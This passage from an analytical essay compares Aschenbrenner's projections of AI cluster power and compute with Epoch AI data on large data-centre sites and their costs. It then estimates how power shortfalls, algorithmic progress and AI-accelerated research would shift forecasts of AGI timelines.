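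Hyperion also shows how electricity can delay a site. By September 2026, three of its nine main buildings were complete and their cooling was nearly ready. Epoch nevertheless expects them to open only at the end of 2028, about two years later, when the local utility plans to finish two gas plants beside the campus. Meta may find a way to open some of the buildings sooner, but the wait for power looks like the kind of constraint Epoch anticipated in its 2024 report.

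### Sites and training clusters

All of these comparisons are between a single site and what Aschenbrenner called a training cluster. A site can hold only part of a cluster, or several clusters. SpaceXAI, the coding company Cursor and Anthropic all use Colossus 2, so a single training run has probably never used all of it. Epoch counts buildings as one data centre if they are near each other and share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them.

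A cluster can also span several sites. Epoch AI lists Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta under the same networking project, and OpenAI likely uses both. Together they have 1,005 MW of IT power and 1.2 million H100-equivalents, enough to match Aschenbrenner's projection for 2026 if they train as one cluster. Epoch AI says that multi-campus clusters are still uncommon and that developers have demonstrated them only below the largest scale.

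By linking sites, OpenAI could reach Aschenbrenner's 2028 figure for chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* report from April 2026 projects 4.2 million H100-equivalents and 2 GW in Shackelford County, Texas, just across the county line from Abilene, by the end of 2028. With Abilene and New Mexico, the total would be 10.3 million H100-equivalents on roughly 6 GW, about 60% of the power Aschenbrenner projected. To use the chips as he imagined, OpenAI would need to open all three sites on time and commit them to the same training run.

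### Extending the trend

The record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that rate, starting from New Carlisle's 1,037 MW in November 2026, the record would reach 10 GW around August 2029 and 100 GW around spring 2032. Using Colossus 2's revised figure would bring both dates forward by less than three months. Converting Aschenbrenner's targets from facility power to IT power would bring the dates forward by about four months. His 100 GW cluster would still arrive more than a year late.

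Power at the largest sites has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3x a year, more slowly than the 3.2x in Aschenbrenner's table. Their computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3x a year, about as fast as he assumed. The difference implies that computation per watt has improved by about 43% a year, close to the 40% that Epoch and EPRI found for leading AI chips.

This match depends on only ten record-setting observations. When Epoch randomly varied its data to allow for errors, most of the resulting growth rates for computing capacity fell between 2.3x and 5.1x a year. If growth continued at 3.3x a year, a single site would have 100 million H100-equivalents in mid-2030, as in Aschenbrenner's table. It would then need about 26 GW of facility power on the ten-month trend.

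The tracked plans don't support either extrapolation. If the trend continued, the largest site would have about 6 GW of IT power at the end of 2028, but the largest plan is for 2.3 GW. In June 2026 Epoch expected a lull until the second half of 2027, when the opening of Cedar Rapids and Hyperion would return computing capacity to its trend. It has since cut its projection for Cedar Rapids by 39% and moved its projected date for Hyperion to the end of 2028. Developers could still start new projects, since the sites Epoch studied took 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. But a 6 GW site due in two years would probably be visible by now.

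A more modest extrapolation starts from Fairwater Wisconsin's planned size in mid-2028 and assumes that the record then doubles every year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the power of leading systems grew at that rate.

| Basis | Largest site, cluster or run in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Epoch's 2024 range for one site | 1 to 5 GW |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | 9 GW |
| Epoch and EPRI, 2025 | 4 to 16 GW |
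| Fairwater Wisconsin's 2028 plan, doubling yearly | 11 to 13 GW |
| Ten-month doubling from November 2026 | 26 GW |
| Aschenbrenner | 100 GW |

The fourth and fifth rows are calculations for mid-2030, converted to facility power. Neither these rows nor the 2025 projections account for whether utilities can supply the electricity. Epoch AI said the growth projected in its study with EPRI might not be feasible by 2030, especially at the upper end.

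Epoch's 2024 range for a single site now looks too low. New Carlisle has passed the range's lower end of 1 GW, and Fairwater Wisconsin is due to reach the middle two years early. One more doubling by 2030 would take Fairwater or a successor past the upper end of 5 GW. The evidence against a single 100 GW cluster is much stronger. Epoch and EPRI considered more than 100 GW plausible in 2030 for all the world's AI data centres combined, and the 99 sites in Epoch's database had a total of 20.4 GW in late 2026.

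### What a trillion dollars buys

Aschenbrenner priced his 2030 cluster at $1 trillion or more. Epoch estimated in 2025 that an AI data centre costs $44 billion per GW of server power, including buildings and land. At that price, $1 trillion buys about 23 GW of server power. Networking, cooling and other overhead bring the facility's total power to about 33 GW, a third of the 100 GW in Aschenbrenner's table. A cluster using 100 GW in total would cost about $3 trillion.

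The discrepancy arises because he assumes that chips get cheaper but not more power-efficient. His 2022 cluster costs $500 million for 10 MW, or $50 billion per GW. By 2030 each H100-equivalent costs about a fifth as much but still needs 1,000 watts, so the cost per GW falls to $10 billion. Epoch finds that the price of AI chips per watt has been almost flat, because computation has become cheaper and more power-efficient at about the same pace. Epoch's 2024 figures gave a higher result, 57 GW, because Epoch assumed then that a dollar of chips would draw twice as much power by 2030.

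Aschenbrenner's price is closer to Epoch's figures for computing hardware than for power. Epoch expects the New Mexico site to cost $66.3 billion. At the same cost per H100-equivalent, $1 trillion would buy 77 million of them, compared with his 100 million. Epoch calculates the cost from the site's power and the hardware from its guess about the chips, so this isn't independent evidence. Still, it suggests that $1 trillion would buy most of the computing he described while using about a third of the electricity.

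If the cluster needed 100 GW, it would draw about three times New York State's peak demand, which Epoch AI puts at around 31 GW. Running at full power all year, it would use 876 terawatt-hours, close to the 1,000 that the International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 for all the world's data centres in 2030. Data centres typically average 60 to 80% of their capacity, so the cluster's actual consumption might be 530 to 700 terawatt-hours a year, still more than half of the projected world total.

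## What a power shortfall does to a timeline forecast

Many forecasts of advanced AI have two parts. The forecaster first guesses how much effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress) a model would need for some capability, and then projects when a developer will have that much. Electricity affects only the second part, through training compute. A forecast can therefore still be right despite a large error about power if the capability needs little effective compute or if better algorithms make up for the missing training compute.

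### What AGI by 2027 depends on

The best-known forecast in Aschenbrenner's essay is that by 2027 AI models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher, which he treats as artificial general intelligence (AGI). He extrapolates from the step between GPT-2 and GPT-4. In the opening chapter, he estimates that effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude over those four years and expects another 3 to 6 in the four years to the end of 2027. Training compute and algorithmic progress each contribute about half an order of magnitude a year. He also expects gains from "unhobbling", changes that let a model make better use of abilities it already has, such as giving it tools.

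The threshold in this forecast is based on an analogy. Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and infers that another jump of the same size would produce something like an expert. Nobody knows how effective compute converts into the ability to do a job, so this inference is less certain than any of the claims about gas turbines.

Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027 doesn't require a 100 GW cluster, so proving that one can't be built by 2030 wouldn't refute it. In Situational Awareness, he reserves that trillion-dollar cluster for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, or for the case where AGI needs more than the roughly $100 billion he expects. At the prices behind his table, $100 billion would buy a little over 10 million H100-equivalents in 2028. The largest site planned for that year would have about half as many, which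 is a small miss for a forecast made in factors of ten.

The 2030 cluster matters more to another of his claims, that AGI will probably either arrive during the current burst of growth or take much longer. He argues that this decade's gains can't be repeated, because companies can raise spending on a cluster from millions of dollars to a trillion but not much further, and designers can specialise chips for AI only once. After that, he expects progress to be several times slower. But if a lack of power delays the trillion-dollar cluster to 2033 or 2035, those gains will be spread over more years. The end of the decade is then less of a turning point, and some of the probability he puts on the 2020s should move to the early 2030s.

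### From a shortfall to a delay

Suppose a forecaster expects developers to reach the threshold on a certain date, but on that date they have only a tenth of the effective compute they need. If effective compute then grows by a factor *g* each year, they close the gap after *t* years, where *g*ᵗ = 10. For a shortfall of any size:

> delay in years = log(shortfall factor) / log(yearly growth of effective compute)

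Effective compute grows each year by the growth in training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. The table shows how much delay a tenfold shortfall causes.

| Growth of training compute | Algorithmic progress | Growth of effective compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x a year | 6x a year | 24x a year | 0.7 years |
| 1.47x | 6x | 8.8x | 1.1 years |
| 1.47x | 2x | 2.9x | 2.1 years |
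| 1.47x | none | 1.47x | 6 years |

These inputs are illustrative. Fourfold growth is roughly the historical trend. A developer would get 1.47x growth if its power grew by 15% a year, as Epoch projected in 2024 for US data centres, and its chips did 28% more computation per watt each year. The last row is an extreme case, included to show how much the other results depend on algorithmic progress.

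The shortfall factor has to be measured in compute, and a power shortage usually causes a smaller compute shortage. If the largest site in 2030 has 12 GW instead of 100 GW, it is short of power by a factor of about eight. But if efficiency keeps improving at recent rates, Aschenbrenner's 100 million H100-equivalents would need only about 26 GW, so 12 GW would run 46 million of them. The site would then be short of compute by a factor of 2.2, which means a delay of three months at the growth rates in the first row and nine months at those in the third. The delay would be shorter if the forecast doesn't need all of his hardware.

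The least certain input is algorithmic progress, in which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes better data as well as better algorithms. The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests of AI models on one scale. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates 3.5x, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2x to 37x.

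Other estimates of algorithmic progress cluster around 3x to 4x a year, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the agreement between three of them is a coincidence. Two measure the cost of training a model, while the third measures the cost of running one, which has fallen mostly because developers use their large models to teach small ones. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate of about 20x for the coming year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. That estimate measures how quickly developers can cheaply reproduce a capability that some model already has. A forecast of AGI needs the rate of progress at the frontier, where developers have no existing model to copy.

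Algorithmic progress may also depend on the growth of training runs. Some methods help little in a small run and a lot in a large one, and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses a 2025 paper that attributes most of the apparent progress to a handful of them. If that is right, a developer whose runs stop growing would lose much of its algorithmic progress too, as in the third row of the table. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects the effect to be small. He guesses that companies measure their progress every few months. Runs don't grow much in that time, so the rates they observe would mostly be gains at a fixed scale. The data is private, and he asks the companies to publish it.

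### When growth slows for years

The formula treats a shortfall as one gap on one date, but a real power shortage would more likely slow growth over several years. The delay would then depend on how far away the threshold was when the slowdown began. A fall in the growth of effective compute from 24x to 2.9x a year would delay a threshold one OOM away by 1.4 years and a threshold three OOMs away by 4.2 years.

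Whitfill and colleagues made a forecast of this kind for a measure of capability called the time horizon. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, defines it as the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled human would take. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon for software tasks doubled every seven months. Their theory of why it grew has two equations:

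> Y = F(A × C)
>
> dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first equation, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the state of algorithms A. In the second, how fast algorithms improve depends on E, the compute a developer uses for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Because compute enters both equations and the observed growth of horizons and compute has been steady, the two growth rates are proportional, so if compute takes twice as long to double, the time horizon does too.

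As a check, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in one family share algorithms but differ in training compute. Horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and tests. The trend flattened somewhat for the largest models, and they don't consider evidence from only two families decisive.

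They then fed the model OpenAI's own spending forecasts, which follow the past trend until about 2028 and slow down afterwards. Under these forecasts, an AI with a one-month time horizon would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If it has to succeed 80% of the time instead of half, the delay is seven years, because more of the progress towards a harder milestone has to happen during the slowdown. Diminishing returns to compute would lengthen the delays further. When they allowed for the flattening in their data, the delay to a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

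These delays depend on the assumption that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. With human researchers added to the model, halving the growth of compute would still cut the growth of horizons by 45%, instead of 50%. But AI researchers improve along with the AI models, so they could in principle speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips. Forecasters call this feedback loop a software-only singularity, and the forecasting model rules it out from the start.

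Whitfill and colleagues based the slowdown on OpenAI's budget. Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI had given a more general reason to expect one in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025). A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, and building a data centre for $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three years. At around $300 billion, chipmakers need new factories, which take four to five years. Overall, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between plan and product. Investors want to see returns before they pay for the next increase, so longer lead times slow the growth of compute. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2x a year. On that trend it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Edelman and Ho think longer lead times would delay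 this to about 2035.

Edelman and Ho admit that builders can sometimes move much faster. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and companies can apply for permits before they have funding. Builders also don't always wait for returns. Oracle started work on OpenAI's New Mexico site before the one in Abilene had reached 1 GW. The wait for power at Meta's Hyperion fits their argument better. They applied the argument to a developer's total hardware. They expected training runs to keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, as developers gave them a larger share of that hardware.

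### Frontier models on small runs

Anthropic's training runs don't seem to have grown as fast as Aschenbrenner projected. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 1e26 FLOP. Aschenbrenner's trend puts 2026 training runs two orders of magnitude above GPT-4, at about 2e27 FLOP, which is at least twenty times what those models used.

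A shortage of power for a single run can't have held these models back. New Carlisle, the Amazon site that Anthropic uses, has the equivalent of roughly 800,000 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed with 8-bit arithmetic, they would perform 1e26 FLOP in about two days. That 1e26 FLOP includes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts at tasks, and this stage often uses chips less efficiently. Even if the whole run went at a tenth of that speed, it would take less than three weeks.

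Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Some of that progress doesn't show up in the size or quality of the initial training. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on his article, lists three successive Claude Sonnet models from 2024 and 2025 that predicted text equally well before reinforcement learning. Their scores on a combined index of benchmarks still rose from 130 to 140.5. Kaplan also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier in future without ever exceeding 1e26 FLOP in one run.

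His word "most" leaves room for exceptions. In the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, and works through an example with 3e26 FLOP for Fable 5.0. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes an earlier guess by Ryan Greenblatt of around 1e27 for Mythos, which would put it within a factor of two of Aschenbrenner's trend. Anthropic says outsiders have usually guessed too high, so the lower figure, about a seventh of the trend, seems more likely.

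Capabilities have been growing faster than before. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours. That is about tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3x at the old rate. In the data behind Whitfill and colleagues' model, horizons and research compute grew at nearly the same rate. The model could therefore explain the new pace only if research compute were also growing about tenfold a year, but the computing capacity of the largest sites has grown 3.3x a year. Either developers have found better methods unusually quickly, or the feedback loop that the model excludes has begun.

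If the new pace continues, models will reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours) around September 2027, six years earlier than in the slowdown forecast. A power shortage that begins in 2028 would come too late to affect that date.

The doubling time seems reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long humans take, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would shift the one-month date by about four months.

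A more serious objection is that these tests overstate what models can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's results with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, gaps of that size equal about a year and a half of progress, and Naam finds that they are widening. This is a good reason to forecast AGI later than the benchmarks suggest, but it isn't evidence that electricity is the cause of the delay.

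### Experiments and AI researchers

Power still matters despite Kaplan's disclosure. He calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The final runs behind OpenAI's released models used about a tenth of its research compute in 2024. A developer short of power could still carry out a run of 1e26 FLOP, but it would have to cut the experiments that made such a small run sufficient. In the delay formula, the shortage would then reduce algorithmic progress as well as the growth of training compute.

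Developers also need chips to run the AI systems that now do part of their research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. At twice the speed, algorithmic progress of 6x a year would become 36x a year. A tenfold shortfall would then cause a delay of only about seven months, even if training compute grew by just 1.47x a year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues responded to the estimate by moving their forecast of a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. The most bullish of them had previously put even odds on its arrival before 2029.

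Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that AI labour has roughly doubled the pace of research without being held back by a shortage of compute for experiments. This rules out only the strictest views of a compute bottleneck. He thinks a bottleneck could still appear later, as AI labour grows faster than the hardware it needs to test ideas.

The evidence for the acceleration is hard to check because Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's rate of progress doubled once, in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to help with research, and that Anthropic's doubled once, in late 2025. Large-scale reinforcement learning could also explain both jumps, if Anthropic adopted it later. In that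 case, the gain may be a one-time increase, and slower growth in compute could still cause the delays of several years that Whitfill and colleagues projected.

Developers can run experiments and AI researchers at scattered sites without fast links between them, so the total power supply matters much more than the limits on a single campus or training run. Situational Awareness separately projects that AI worldwide will use as much electricity in 2030 as the United States generated in 2024, or about 485 GW running continuously. This is nearly five times the 100 GW that Epoch and EPRI considered plausible. But the same hardware would need about 126 GW if each H100-equivalent drew 260 watts, as recent trends imply for 2030, instead of Aschenbrenner's 1,000.
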